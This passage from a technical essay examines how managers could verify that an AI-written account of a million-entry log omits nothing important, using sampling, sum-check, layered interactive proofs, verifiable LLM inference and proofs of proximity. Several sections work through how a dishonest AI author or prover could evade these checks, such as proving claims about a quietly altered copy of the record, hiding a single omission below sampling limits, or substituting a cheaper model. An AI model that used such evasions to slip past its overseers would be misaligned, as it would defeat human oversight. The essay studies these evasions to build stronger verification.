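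For the payment report, the check may well be no harder than doing the work, because writing a report that the managers know to be complete would also take them 2,800 hours. But the check is still far more work than they can do, and step 3 of the argument depends on their being able to do it.

The commenters also disagree about how reliable a check has to be. One argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that few people would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. The reply is that nobody would be competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegation needs only a "meaningful probability" of catching serious faults. Random sampling provides that probability when an account omits a thousand important entries, but not when it omits only one, because of the q/N limit.

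The most useful reply for accounts concerns flaws that somebody has already found. The commenter says that determining whether a large program has a security hole is very hard, but verifying a correct report of one is usually easy. The commenter cites a contest for programs with deliberately disguised faults, whose entries laypeople can understand fairly quickly once someone explains the trick. Omissions are similar. A manager who is told about entry 639,870 can read it, search the account for any mention of the deletion, and reach a verdict within minutes.

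Another participant objects that an AI system can keep naming problems for people to fix without ever giving them grounds to believe that none remain. The managers can easily confirm each reported omission, and correcting it improves the account. But when the reports stop, they can't tell whether the account is complete or whoever was looking has missed something.

### Output and certified output

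Checking an account can take more work than writing it because, although a careful author checks the account too, an author can also deliver it unchecked. An output is the account the author delivers. It is a certified output if the author has done enough work to know that it has the required property, which here is that no important entry is missing.

Suppose an AI system queries 40 entries at random and describes each accurately. Every sentence in its output is true. With great luck, the output might also contain everything important, but no one, including the system, would know that it did. To certify that nothing is missing, the system has to examine all 1,000,000 entries, because the proof that N queries are necessary applies to the writer of an output as well as its reader.

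| Task | Queries |
|---|---|
| Write 40 true claims | 40 |
| Check those 40 claims | 40 |
| Write an account and know that it omits nothing important | 1,000,000 |
| Check that an account omits nothing important | 1,000,000 |
| Check one reported omission | 1 |

Verifying the coverage claim therefore takes 25,000 times as much work as generation if generation means writing 40 true sentences, but the same amount if it means producing a certified output. A commenter on Wentworth's post argues more generally that checking whether a list of all the things with some property is complete cannot be harder than producing such a list with certainty, because the checker can produce the list again and compare the two. The managers could likewise repeat whatever the author did to certify the account, if they are as good as the author at judging entries.

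The saying thus holds for certified generation, but only in the sense that verification is no harder, whereas Leike and Christiano need it to be much easier. Leike says that if reviewers suspect an AI-written program contains a trap and so do not dare to run it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw. The same number of queries can also take very different amounts of time, since an AI system may get through a million entries far faster than a person.

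A summariser has often read every entry in the record before writing, and may have established that its account leaves out nothing important. The managers might hope to benefit from this reading, as they would with other kinds of work. Someone who multiplies two primes can name them, so the customer only has to repeat the multiplication and check that both numbers are prime. Someone who writes a program without loops can point to the absence of loops. In both cases, the person making the claim can give grounds for it that are easy to check.

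Without a fingerprint or some other trusted information about the record, an account's author cannot turn its reading of the record into a short proof that the managers could check. Even if the author supplies a verdict on each of the million entries, the replay argument applies, because a dishonest author could send the same verdicts about a flawed record.

Wei suggests that people can make verification easier by doing some of the work in advance, as a teacher does by preparing an answer key. Suppose a trusted person reads the whole record once and finds 200 important entries. Checking an account against that list would then take 200 comparisons instead of a million. This is worthwhile if the company wants to compare many accounts of the same record, for example to choose between AI systems. For a single account, the list saves no work, because making it requires reading the whole record.

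His essay also proposes what he calls verifier's law, which says that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If he is right, training should improve the truth of an account's sentences more readily than its coverage, because a trainer can check each sentence and reward the system if it is correct. Rewarding good coverage requires a list of what the account should have contained.

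A comment on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* distinguishes tasks that are hard to verify only because checking them takes a lot of resources from those that are hard to verify for other reasons. Checking that nothing important was omitted is the first kind of task if importance can be tested mechanically, and a computer program could go through a million entries quickly. If importance depends on judgement, more computing power may not be enough.

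### Stored records and possible runs

The comparison with NP and coNP does not apply to a stored log. Those classes concern how work grows with the length of the input, and here the log is itself the input. If one look is enough to judge an entry, a program can find an omission in the log or confirm that there is none in time proportional to N. Both tasks therefore take polynomial time, which puts them in P, where the difference between NP and coNP disappears.

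The difference in queries would remain even if somebody proved that P equals NP. In that case, according to *Proofs and Computation*, "you get whatever you wish", as long as you can verify that you have it. It would become feasible to find a valid colouring for a map, or to establish that none exists. But no calculation can reveal the content of an entry that nobody has read.

A true coNP problem arises when the "record" is implicit because a short description stands for a vast number of cases. Suppose the managers want to know whether the payment program could ever charge a customer twice. If the program takes a 64-bit number as input, it has 2⁶⁴ possible runs, or about 18 billion billion. The program may fit on a page, but testing every input at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. A single input that causes a double charge is a witness that the program is faulty, and anyone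 can check it with one run, but the claim that no such input exists covers all 2⁶⁴ runs.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described this asymmetry when he said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing v. informal reasoning* disputes a common use of the remark to argue that reasoning informally about a program matters more than testing it. The remark is still true of any program with too many possible inputs to try them all.

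An implicit record has one advantage over a stored log. The verifier holds the whole program, which determines all 2⁶⁴ runs, even though the verifier cannot work through them. A dishonest prover therefore cannot swap one run for another without contradicting the program. Interactive proofs use this to let a verifier with limited time check some claims about every case at once.

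## Interactive proofs: showing that the number of omissions is zero

In an interactive proof, a verifier asks random questions about a claim, and a prover must give consistent answers. The most useful method is the sum-check protocol of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, which checks the total of a sum too long for the verifier to add up. ZKProof (2020), a forum for research on cryptographic proofs, says that designers of interactive proofs need "only one hammer", the sum-check protocol.

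The bits of the simplified record, in which a 1 marks an omission, add up to the number of omissions. The account therefore omits nothing important exactly when

> b₁ + b₂ + … + b_N = 0

This turns a claim about every entry into a claim about one number. The protocol matters when the bits take a lot of computation to work out or the verifier no longer has the record. Any computer could add a million known bits without it, but that simple case shows how the protocol works.

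### From a table to a polynomial

The protocol uses arithmetic modulo a prime p, which keeps only the remainder after division by p. Modulo 101, 50 + 51 equals 0, and −108 equals 94 because −108 + 202 = 94. Addition and multiplication follow the usual rules, and because 101 is prime, division by anything except 0 also works. Two different straight lines therefore still meet in at most one point, and two different polynomials of degree d (the highest power of the variable) agree in at most d points.

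Take a record with four entries, and number them with two binary digits: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Suppose that only (1,0) is an omission. The following polynomial has the value 1 at (1,0) and the value 0 at the other three entries:

> f(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − x₂)

The polynomial f also has values at pairs that are not entries in the table. At (7,20) it equals 7 × (1 − 20) = −133, which is 69 modulo 101. Mathematicians call f the multilinear extension of the table. It is the only polynomial that matches the table at all four entries and contains no squares or higher powers of x₁ or x₂. Every table of 2ⁿ numbers has such an extension, with n variables.

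The extension makes a single omission detectable at almost every point. In the table, the omission shows at one position in four, and in a table of a million bits it would show at one in a million. But x₁(1 − x₂) is 0 only if x₁ = 0 or x₂ = 1, which is true of 201 of the 10,201 possible pairs modulo 101. At the other 98% of pairs, the polynomial is nonzero, while a clean record's polynomial is 0 everywhere. Evaluating the extension at a random pair is therefore much more likely to reveal the omission than checking a random position in the table.

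### A false claim in two rounds

The true number of omissions is 1, but suppose that the prover claims it is 0. The conversation takes one round for each variable.

1. The prover has to send f(X,0) + f(X,1), the sum with the first variable left open. The correct answer is X(1 − 0) + X(1 − 1) = X. The verifier adds the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 and compares the result with the claimed total. The correct polynomial would give 0 + 1 = 1 and expose the false claim, so the prover sends X + 50 instead. Its values are 50 and 51, which add up to 0 modulo 101, and it passes.
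2. The verifier picks a random number, 7, and sends it to the prover. If X + 50 were correct, f(7,0) + f(7,1) would be 57. The verifier now expects this total.
3. The prover has to send f(7,X), which is 7 − 7X. The values of that polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 7, not 57, so the prover sends 32 − 7X. Its values are 32 and 25, which do add up to 57.
4. The verifier picks another random number, 20. According to the prover's polynomial, f(7,20) should be 32 − 140 = −108, or 94.
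5. No variable is left open, so the verifier works out f(7,20) from the record. The value is 69, and the verifier rejects the claim.

The prover's answers and the correct ones never came back together:

| | Prover | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Number of omissions | 0 | 1 |
| First polynomial | X + 50 | X |
| Its value at 7 | 57 | 7 |
| Second polynomial | 32 − 7X | 7 − 7X |
| Its value at 20 | 94 | 69 |

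To hide a false total, the prover must send a false polynomial, which commits it to another false total in the next round unless that polynomial happens to agree with the correct one at the number the verifier picks. X + 50 and X always differ by 50, so this prover had no chance of escaping in the first round. 15 − 30X would have been a better choice. Its values at 0 and 1 also add up to 0, but at 7 it has the correct value, because 15 − 210 = −195, which is 7 modulo 101. After the verifier picked 7, the prover could have answered truthfully, and the verifier would have accepted the false claim.

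A prover that doesn't know the next question has to guess where the lines should cross, and it guesses right with a probability of 1 in 101. With two rounds, the total risk is at most 2/101, or about 2%. The general bound appears in Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a system that uses the protocol to prove what a language model computed:

> Probability that the verifier accepts a false total ≤ nd/p

Here n is the number of variables and d is the highest degree in any one of them. An honest prover passes every test, so the protocol has perfect completeness.

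### Why the prime must exceed N

The protocol checks the number of omissions modulo a prime p. If the verifier used p = 101 for the company's million entries, an account with 101 omissions would have a count of 0 modulo 101 and pass every test. Choosing a prime larger than N prevents this, because the count lies between 0 and N, and 0 is the only multiple of p in that range.

The same problem arises in real systems. Solberg's prover performs about 108 billion look-ups in tables of permitted values to prove one run of a model on 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), but its prime, p, is only about 2.1 billion. If a dishonest prover used the same forbidden value exactly p times, the evidence would cancel to zero. Solberg therefore divides the look-ups into 103 groups, each smaller than p, and checks each group separately.

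A zerocheck, another part of Solberg's system, avoids cancellation by multiplying each position's value by its own random weight before adding. If any value is not zero, the weighted total is almost surely not zero. This helps when the values are not known to be bits, since a 5 and a −5 would cancel in a plain sum.

A larger prime also makes the verifier harder to fool. The company's million entries fit into a table of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 positions, with zeros in the unused ones. Each entry number has 20 binary digits, so the protocol takes 20 rounds. In each round, the prover sends two numbers that describe a straight line, and the verifier replies with one number. With a prime just above 2²⁰, the chance that the verifier accepts a false total is at most about 1 in 50,000. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, it is less than 1 in 10¹⁷.

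### The last value depends on every entry

These figures seem to contradict the q/N limit on the chance of catching a single omission. The explanation is in step 5, where the verifier worked out f(7,20) from the record. For any table of four bits, the value of the extension at that point is

> f(7,20) = 13 b₀₀ + 82 b₀₁ + 69 b₁₀ + 39 b₁₁

The weight of b₁₀, for example, is 7 × (1 − 20), or 69 modulo 101. None of the weights is 0, so a change in any one bit changes the result. A verifier that skipped b₁₀ could not determine whether the value was 0 or 69, and would have to take the prover's word for the deciding value.

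a16z crypto's *The Sum-check Protocol* describes the protocol as reducing a sum over all inputs to the value at a single input. The reduction can save a great deal of computing. But if the polynomial comes from a stored table, that single value takes N queries, and a verifier that reads the whole simplified record might as well look for a 1. Interaction removes the cost of computing, not the cost of reading.

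### A fingerprint kept while the log is written

The verifier need not return to the record if it collects the last value as the entries go past. *Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (Cormode, Thaler and Yi, 2011) develops this idea for a business that stores its data with a cloud provider. The business sees each item once, during upload, and keeps no copy. Later it wants to know that the provider's answers are correct and that the provider has not "missed out some data".

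The verifier picks the random point before the first item arrives and keeps it secret. It starts a running total at 0 and, for each item, adds the item's value times the weight of its position. In the four-entry example, with the secret point (7,20), the total stays at 0 for the first two entries, rises to 69 at (1,0) and stays there. The final total is a fingerprint of the whole table. For 2²⁰ positions, the verifier stores only 20 coordinates and the total, which take up 168 bytes for the company's whole week when p = 2⁶¹ − 1.

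Different tables rarely have the same fingerprint. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, which Georgetown University's *Lecture 3* covers alongside fingerprints, two different polynomials of total degree at most D agree at a random point with probability at most D/p. For polynomials in 20 variables with no variable squared, D is 20.

A further difficulty is that the omission bits don't exist while the agents are writing the log, because nobody has written the account yet. Suppose that the importance test is mechanical. A small trusted program can apply the test to each entry as it arrives and keep a fingerprint A of the important entries. Once the account is ready, the managers can calculate the fingerprint B of the reflected entries at the same secret point. If an account reflects only the entries it points to, this means adding 40 weights. The number of omissions is the sum, over all entries x,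 of

> important(x) × (1 − reflected(x))

The verifier already has A and B, so it can compute the last value it needs, A × (1 − B). Each variable now appears in both factors, so the prover's polynomials have degree 2 and the error bound doubles to 40/p. If one sentence covers an unbroken range of entries, the managers can use a method from Cormode and colleagues to calculate B faster than by adding the weights one by one.

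If the managers choose the importance test before the week begins, they may not need a fingerprint. A trusted counter could record the number of important entries, say 200. If the account points to 200 different entries and the managers look them up and find that each is important, nothing is missing. This works only if the entries they look up are genuine, whereas with a fingerprint the provider can hold the only copy of the log. A fingerprint of all the entries, not only the important ones, also lets the managers ask questions that nobody had thought of when the log was written. Cormode and colleagues point out that their problems would be easy if the question were fixed before the data arrived.

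The verifier must keep the random point secret until the protocol starts. At (7,20), a record whose only omission is (0,1) has the fingerprint 82, and so does a record with omissions at (0,0) and (1,0), since 13 + 69 = 82. A prover that knew the point could therefore swap one record for the other. During the protocol, the verifier reveals the coordinates one at a time, each after the prover has committed to a polynomial. This makes a fingerprint safe to use only once, so the managers need a new one for each question. Each takes only 168 bytes, so they can keep thousands, but they have to start all of them before the first entry.

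### IP = PSPACE and the unlimited prover

The payment program from the previous section has 2⁶⁴ possible runs, but its verifier doesn't have the reading problem, because it may be able to calculate the last value from the program's short text.

To do this, it translates logic into arithmetic. "A and B" becomes A × B, and "not A" becomes 1 − A, so "x₁ and not x₂" becomes x₁(1 − x₂). If a formula of moderate length describes the inputs that cause a double charge, its translation is a polynomial that the verifier can evaluate directly at any point. The sum of this polynomial over all 2⁶⁴ inputs is the number that cause a double charge. Sixty-four rounds of sum-check can then show that this number is 0, if the prime is larger than 2⁶⁴.

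When a map cannot be coloured with three colours, a conversation between a prover and a verifier can replace the missing short witness by showing that the number of valid colourings is 0. For a map of 48 regions, with each region's colour written as two binary digits, the protocol takes 96 rounds. The other problems in coNP also have interactive proofs of this kind.

Adi Shamir extended the technique to prove that the problems with efficient interactive proofs are, in the words of *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (2011), "exactly the set of problems that can be computed in polynomial space". Computer scientists write this as IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems with an interactive proof in which the verifier works in polynomial time and uses random numbers. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input's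 length, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and coNP and, most researchers believe, much more.

The theorem makes no assumption about the prover's honesty, and no amount of computing power helps a prover with a false claim. But it assumes that an honest prover can compute the correct answers. In the 64-round proof about the payment program, the first polynomial is a sum over 2⁶³ inputs for each value of the first digit, which would take centuries to add up. Cormode and colleagues observe that provers in such systems usually need more than polynomial time, and that the systems therefore had little practical effect.

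Nor does the theorem help with a stored log, because it allows the verifier enough time to read its whole input.

### Provers with ordinary computers

In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (GKR) published a protocol for provers without unlimited computing power, in a paper subtitled *Interactive Proofs for Muggles*. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture calls such proofs "doubly efficient" because the prover's running time matters as well as the verifier's.

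The prover first writes the computation as layers of additions and multiplications. The input is at the bottom, the result is at the top, and each layer uses only values from the layer below. The values in a layer form a table, and that table has an extension. Each value in the layer is also a sum over the layer below, in which most terms are 0 because only two of the lower values feed into it. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), which applies the protocol to language models, describes how the proof moves down through the layers:

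1. The prover states the result, which is a claim about the top layer.
2. A sum-check reduces this to a claim about the extension of the layer below at a random point.
3. Another sum-check reduces that claim to one about the next layer down, and so on.
4. At the bottom, the claim is about the extension of the input at a random point. The verifier calculates this value itself or compares it with a fingerprint.

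The verifier never sees the intermediate values. Suppose the company's mechanical importance test takes 1,000 additions and multiplications per entry, arranged in 30 layers. The test runs on all million entries in parallel, and about 20 more layers add up the results in pairs, which makes about a billion operations in about 50 layers. Each layer has fewer than 2³⁰ values, so two 30-bit strings are enough to identify the two values that feed into an operation. A sum-check for one layer therefore takes at most 60 rounds, and the whole proof takes about 3,000 short rounds.

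The protocol suits computations with few layers and a regular pattern of connections. A verifier can evaluate the polynomial for a regular pattern quickly, but would have to read an irregular one piece by piece. Cormode and colleagues show that for every problem in log-space uniform NC, a verifier can read the input once and use memory and communication that grow only as a power of log N. NC contains the problems that many processors can solve very quickly in parallel, and "log-space uniform" means that a program with very little memory can describe the layers. The protocol is therefore well suited to a test that checks each entry separately, and poorly suited to a long calculation in which each step depends on the one before.

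### When a language model decides what is important

Few useful importance tests are mechanical, so the managers might have a language model read the account together with a group of entries and report any important entry missing from the account. Running the model is a very long calculation, and someone other than the managers may run it. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) warn in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that a dishonest provider can replace an expensive model with a weaker, cheaper one. A proof can show that a particular model, given a particular prompt, produced a particular verdict.

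Much of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. Each number in a product of two matrices is a sum of products, so sum-check applies directly. Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models Solberg tests, represents each token by 5,120 numbers, so a sum over them takes 13 rounds. The remaining steps, such as rounding, need other methods, including the look-ups described above.

These systems also don't need a live conversation. The prover computes each "random" question by applying a cryptographic hash function to everything it has sent so far, which produces unpredictable numbers. It can't learn the next question until it has fixed its answer to the last one. Anybody can check the resulting file later. But a dishonest prover can retry in private until it gets a convenient question, so the chance of error in each round has to be extremely small. Solberg puts it at 2⁻¹⁰³. A prover that computed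 2⁶⁰ hashes would still have at most a 2⁻⁴³ chance of success.

The time needed to produce such proofs has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Solberg lists this as the time for 2,048 tokens and notes that one pass can cover a prompt and its whole reply. *DiFR* instead assumes a separate proof for each token, so it estimates about 18 days for a 2,000-token reply and concludes that such proofs are impractical.

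In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor (GPU), for a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model. Solberg also published results for Sable in November 2026.

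| System | Model | Time to prove 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | about 390 seconds |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 14.3 hours |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | about 9 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | about 23 seconds |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different things, so the table shows only the rough scale. Proving is still much slower than running the model. Help Net Security puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 times the usual GPU time, and 94 times under the heaviest load. A Sable proof for Qwen2.5-32B takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers.

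Suppose each entry in the company's log has 100 tokens, and a 4,096-token prompt holds the instructions, the account and 25 entries. The million entries then need 40,000 prompts. Solberg's prover handles four such prompts together in 253 seconds, at about 4.4 cents per prompt, so the whole log would take about 700 GPU-hours and cost about $1,760. A single processor core could check the proofs in about 75 hours, but the files would take up more than two terabytes.

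This is affordable for an important investigation, but rerunning the model would be cheaper. By Solberg's figures, running it on all 40,000 prompts without a proof would take less than 16 GPU-hours and cost about $39. Sable is meant for models whose parameters are public, and its verifier needs the full text of every prompt. Managers who have the parameters and prompts could run the test again themselves, and because Sable's arithmetic is exact, they would get the same result down to the last bit. The proof is worth its price mainly when the people who need convincing cannot run the model, for example because they have no suitable GPU.

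FlashProve also works with secret parameters. The provider publishes a commitment to them, which takes about 39 minutes to prepare and can then be used for roughly 16 million requests. Solberg explains that each proof covers only one token of output by default, but one token is enough for the verdict "important" or "unimportant". The difficulty is the number of proofs. Checking each one takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, so with one full-length request per log entry, checking a million in sequence would take about 4,700 hours, compared with 2,800 for a person reading the log. Several machines could share the work. Using proofs that each cover several prompts would also help, since Sable's verifier takes 27 seconds for four prompts and 19 for one.

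Both systems prove what an integer version of the model answers, which may differ from the original model's answer. They use integers because ordinary language models use rounded decimal numbers, and the result can change with the order in which a GPU adds them. In Solberg's tests on Wikipedia text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The disagreements probably occur mostly where several words are about equally likely, so a clear verdict on an entry should change less often than one time in seven. The managers can avoid this problem by testing the integer version and using only that.

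A valid proof also doesn't show that the model's verdict was right, and the limited length of a prompt makes some mistakes likely. According to Infobae, FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, or about ten entries at 100 tokens each. The deletion in entry 639,870 and the test run in entry 640,118 are 248 entries apart, so one prompt cannot hold both and everything in between. The model could judge the deletion to be unimportant, and the proof would correctly confirm that it did.

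## Probabilistically checkable proofs and the need to encode the record first

A verifier that uses the sum-check protocol must either process the whole record or have kept a fingerprint of it. Probabilistically checkable proofs, or PCPs, seem to require neither. The prover writes one long proof in a special format, and the verifier reads a few randomly chosen positions. The number of positions does not grow with the length of the proof.

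The PCP theorem, which computer scientists proved in the early 1990s, applies to every problem in NP. For each problem there is a proof format and a polynomial-time verifier that reads a fixed number of bits of the proof, such that:

- If the claim is true, some proof makes the verifier accept every time.
- If the claim is false, the verifier rejects every supposed proof with probability at least 1/2.

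Repeating the check independently twenty times reduces the chance of accepting a false claim to about one in a million. If a mechanical test determines what is important, the claim that a report covers everything important in a stored log can have a probabilistically checkable proof, because every problem in P is also in NP.

An important forerunner of the theorem, *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* by Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991), started from a problem like the managers'. Some proofs are too long for one person to check, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which fills an estimated 15,000 pages. The researchers showed how to turn any formal proof into a "transparent" one, which a verifier can check in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the proof's length. That logarithm stays small even for enormous proofs. They note that the logarithm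 of the number of particles in the visible universe is under 300.

### How one error spreads

An ordinary proof can be wrong in a single place. Suppose a map has 100 borders and no valid three-colouring. A dishonest prover may still find a colouring in which only one border has the same colour on both sides. A verifier that checks one random border has a 1% chance of finding the error.

Now suppose the verifier also has a table with one entry for every group of borders, showing whether the number of faulty borders in the group is odd or even. For a valid colouring, every entry is "even". If one border is faulty, half of all groups contain it, so half of the entries are "odd". The same is true for any larger number of faulty borders, because exactly half of the groups contain an odd number of them. Checking one random entry would therefore expose a bad colouring with probability 1/2.

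But the prover writes the table, so it could put "even" everywhere. The verifier therefore has to test the table by comparing entries. It can pick two random groups, A and B, and look up the entry for a third group made up of the borders that belong to exactly one of them. If the entries for A and B are both "odd", the third must be "even". A table that passes nearly all such tests must match the correct table for some set of faulty borders in almost every entry.

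A table in which every entry is "even" also passes, because that is the correct table when no border is faulty. Real PCPs therefore store the colours in a similarly redundant form too, and use further comparisons to check that the faults match the colours. A prover that changes one entry to hide a fault then contradicts many others, and if it changes those too, it breaks the rules of colouring. When no valid colouring exists, every proof fails a constant share of the tests.

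The table in this example would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries. Practical designs get the same effect from polynomials, which need much less space. Babai and colleagues turn a proof of length L into one of length about L^(1+ε) for any positive ε, although a smaller ε makes the verifier slower.

### The record is part of the claim

The PCP theorem limits how much of the proof the verifier reads, but the verifier still reads the whole claim. In the colouring example, the claim is about a particular map, and the verifier needs the map to know which regions share a border. The managers' claim is that the account omits nothing important from the record, so the record is part of the claim and the verifier must read all million entries. It can then check the claim directly, without a proof.

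A verifier that skips most of the record can accept a valid proof about the wrong record. A dishonest author can copy the record, replace entry 639,870 with a harmless file listing, and write a flawless PCP that the account omits nothing important from the altered copy. Every position of the proof that the verifier reads will be correct. The altered copy differs from the real record only at entry 639,870, and a verifier that makes q queries to the record reads that entry with probability at most q/N.

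The verifier that Babai and colleagues described in 1991 works only if it receives the claim in a special encoding. Otherwise, they warn, the proof could be a correct proof of a slightly modified, "and therefore irrelevant", theorem.

### Proofs of proximity

Later researchers asked what a verifier can learn without such an encoding. In *Robust PCPs of Proximity, Shorter PCPs and Applications to Coding*, Ben-Sasson, Goldreich and colleagues (2005) developed PCPs of proximity, which Dinur and Reingold proposed independently. In these proofs, the input has two parts. The verifier reads all of the first part but can only query the second. For the managers, the first part would be the account and the importance test, and the second would be the record.

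The guarantee depends on distance, meaning the share of the record's positions that would have to change to make the claim true. For a chosen distance e, the verifier must accept a valid record that comes with the right proof. If a record is farther than e from every valid one, the verifier must reject it with high probability, whatever the proof. The verifier may accept or reject an invalid record that is within distance e of a valid one.

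*Short PCPs Verifiable in Polylogarithmic Time* (Ben-Sasson, Goldreich and colleagues, 2006) constructs such proofs for all of NP. The verifier's time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the record's length, and the proof is longer than an ordinary one by a similarly small factor. However, the paper notes that the verifier "cannot guarantee that the input is in the language", only that it is close to something that is.

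With N at one million, a record with one omission is at distance one in a million from a clean record. A verifier with e = 0.1% may accept it, or even a record with 1,000 omissions. Making e smaller does not help if the number of queries stays fixed. *Quantum Interactive Oracle Proofs* (2026) quotes a standard result in which the guaranteed chance of rejection is proportional to the distance. At a distance of 1/N, that guarantee is a constant divided by a million, the same limit as q/N.

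Letting the verifier ask questions leads to interactive proofs of proximity. In *Interactive proofs of proximity*, Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson (2013) wanted to let a client delegate a computation on data it has no time to read. Goldreich (2026), in *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)*, mentions a trivial version that shows how such proofs work. The prover sends the verifier a copy of the entire record. The verifier runs any checks it likes on the copy, then compares it with the real record at about 1/e random positions.

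By the rule of three, 3,000 matching comparisons suggest that the copy is wrong in at most about 0.1% of positions. But if the author has altered only entry 639,870, the copy still has a 99.7% chance of passing all 3,000 comparisons.

The trivial version also makes the verifier receive and process a million entries. Rothblum and colleagues avoid this for every problem in NC, the class of problems suited to parallel processing. For N entries, their verifier makes roughly √N queries and exchanges √N bits with the prover, which is about 1,000 of each for a million entries, apart from factors that grow more slowly.

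Their protocol begins with the layered proof of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, which turns a claim about the whole record into a claim about the value of the record's extension at a random point. Without a fingerprint, the verifier can test only whether the record is close to one whose extension has that value. But so many records are close to a flawed one that some will have the claimed value by chance.

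The verifier therefore runs many copies of the layered proof at once and obtains claimed values at many random points. For e = 0.1%, about 10^3,432 records lie within 1,000 changes of a given one. If each invalid record has at most an even chance of matching the claimed value at one point, its chance of matching at t points is at most 1 in 2ᵗ. Since 10^3,432 is about 2^11,400, using slightly more than 11,400 points makes it very unlikely that any invalid record among them matches at every point.

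This reasoning works only if every record within the chosen distance is invalid. A record with one omission differs only slightly from a clean record that matches every claimed value. The prover can answer all the questions about the clean record, and the verifier will find that the real record is close enough to it.

### Setting the distance to one entry

If the verifier sets the protocol to a distance of e, the costs are roughly:

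> Queries ≈ 1/e, and communication ≈ eN

For N = 1,000,000, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this gives:

| Distance e | Omissions at that distance | Queries to the record | Communication in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1/N | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

Goldreich calls it a false impression that a stricter check needs less communication, though the last column seems to suggest it. A verifier that only has to detect a distance of 10% can also run the protocol at any smaller distance, so it can use any row of the table and make more queries to reduce communication. A verifier that has to detect a single omission can use only the last row, where it reads the whole record. Strictly, e has to be slightly below 1/N, because the verifier is only required to reject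 records whose distance is greater than e.

Aaronson, Gur and colleagues (2023) note in *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* that checking any nontrivial claim takes at least on the order of 1/e queries. By the rule of three, a verifier can check coverage with about that many queries without a prover. The prover is useful for claims that are harder to test by sampling. For example, Rothblum and colleagues' verifier can check whether most bits of a string are 1 with far fewer queries than any method without a prover.

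Aaronson and colleagues also study a distance that weights each entry by the verifier's chance of drawing it. Suppose the managers' sampler draws from the 10,000 risky entries two-thirds of the time. One omission among them then has a distance of 1/15,000, so detecting it takes on the order of 15,000 queries instead of a million. An omission anywhere else has a distance of about one in three million. Like uneven sampling, the weights shift the verifier's effort towards the entries that somebody has guessed to be risky.

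### What recent work changes

Much recent work on proofs of proximity reduces the other resources they need or uses them as components. *Batch Verification and Proofs of Proximity with Polylog Overhead* (Rothblum and Rothblum, 2026; first published in 2020) reduces the product of queries and communication to N times a power of log N. Under a cryptographic assumption, no protocol that handles every problem in NC can do much better. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025) uses proofs of proximity as an intermediate step in checking many claims together.

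*How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which applies interactive proofs to AI safety, relies on a proof of proximity to check what it calls robust circuits. A single entry can reverse a verdict on coverage, so the verdict is not robust in the everyday sense. The tolerant proofs that Couteau and colleagues use to evaluate AI models suit coverage even less, because they are designed to accept a small amount of error. Couteau and colleagues also limit how much of the input an honest prover must read, but this does not reduce the number of queries needed to find one omission.

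Quantum computers could reduce that number. A quantum verifier can query many positions in the record at once, in superposition, although measuring the result reveals only limited information about them. *Quantum Interactive Proofs of Proximity* (Wood, 2026) reduced both queries and communication for problems in NC from about N^(1/2) to about N^(2/5). For a million entries, each falls from about 1,000 to about 250, again without logarithmic factors. But the protocol achieves this at e = N^(−3/5), which corresponds to about 250 omissions, so it may still accept a record with a single omission.

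The number of queries at other distances is roughly

> 1/(e^(3/2) × √N) + 1/√e

When e = 1/N, the first term is N, so the verifier again needs about a million queries. The protocol saves queries by having the prover split a long sum into blocks, so that the verifier can search for a block with a false total. At this distance, communication of eN allows only one block, so the verifier can't narrow its search.

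Another of Wood's results allows a more favourable answer for quantum verifiers. He applies a quantum version of the replay argument to a record in which one of m entries, chosen at random, has changed. An ordinary verifier that makes q queries detects the change with probability on the order of q/m, while the average effect of the change on a quantum verifier is at most 2q/√m. To accept clean records with probability 2/3 and flawed ones with probability 1/3, a quantum verifier must therefore make at least about 167 queries to a record of a million entries, compared with about 333,000 for an ordinary verifier.

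A quantum search method that Lov Grover published in 1996 comes fairly close to this limit. It finds a single 1 among a million bits with about 800 queries. Quantum verifiers thus reduce the number of queries in the single-omission case from about N to about √N, but they search the record themselves, without help from a prover. They also need a memory that answers queries in superposition, which ordinary log storage does not. Copying the log into such a memory would require reading all million entries first.

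### Storing the record in an error-correcting code

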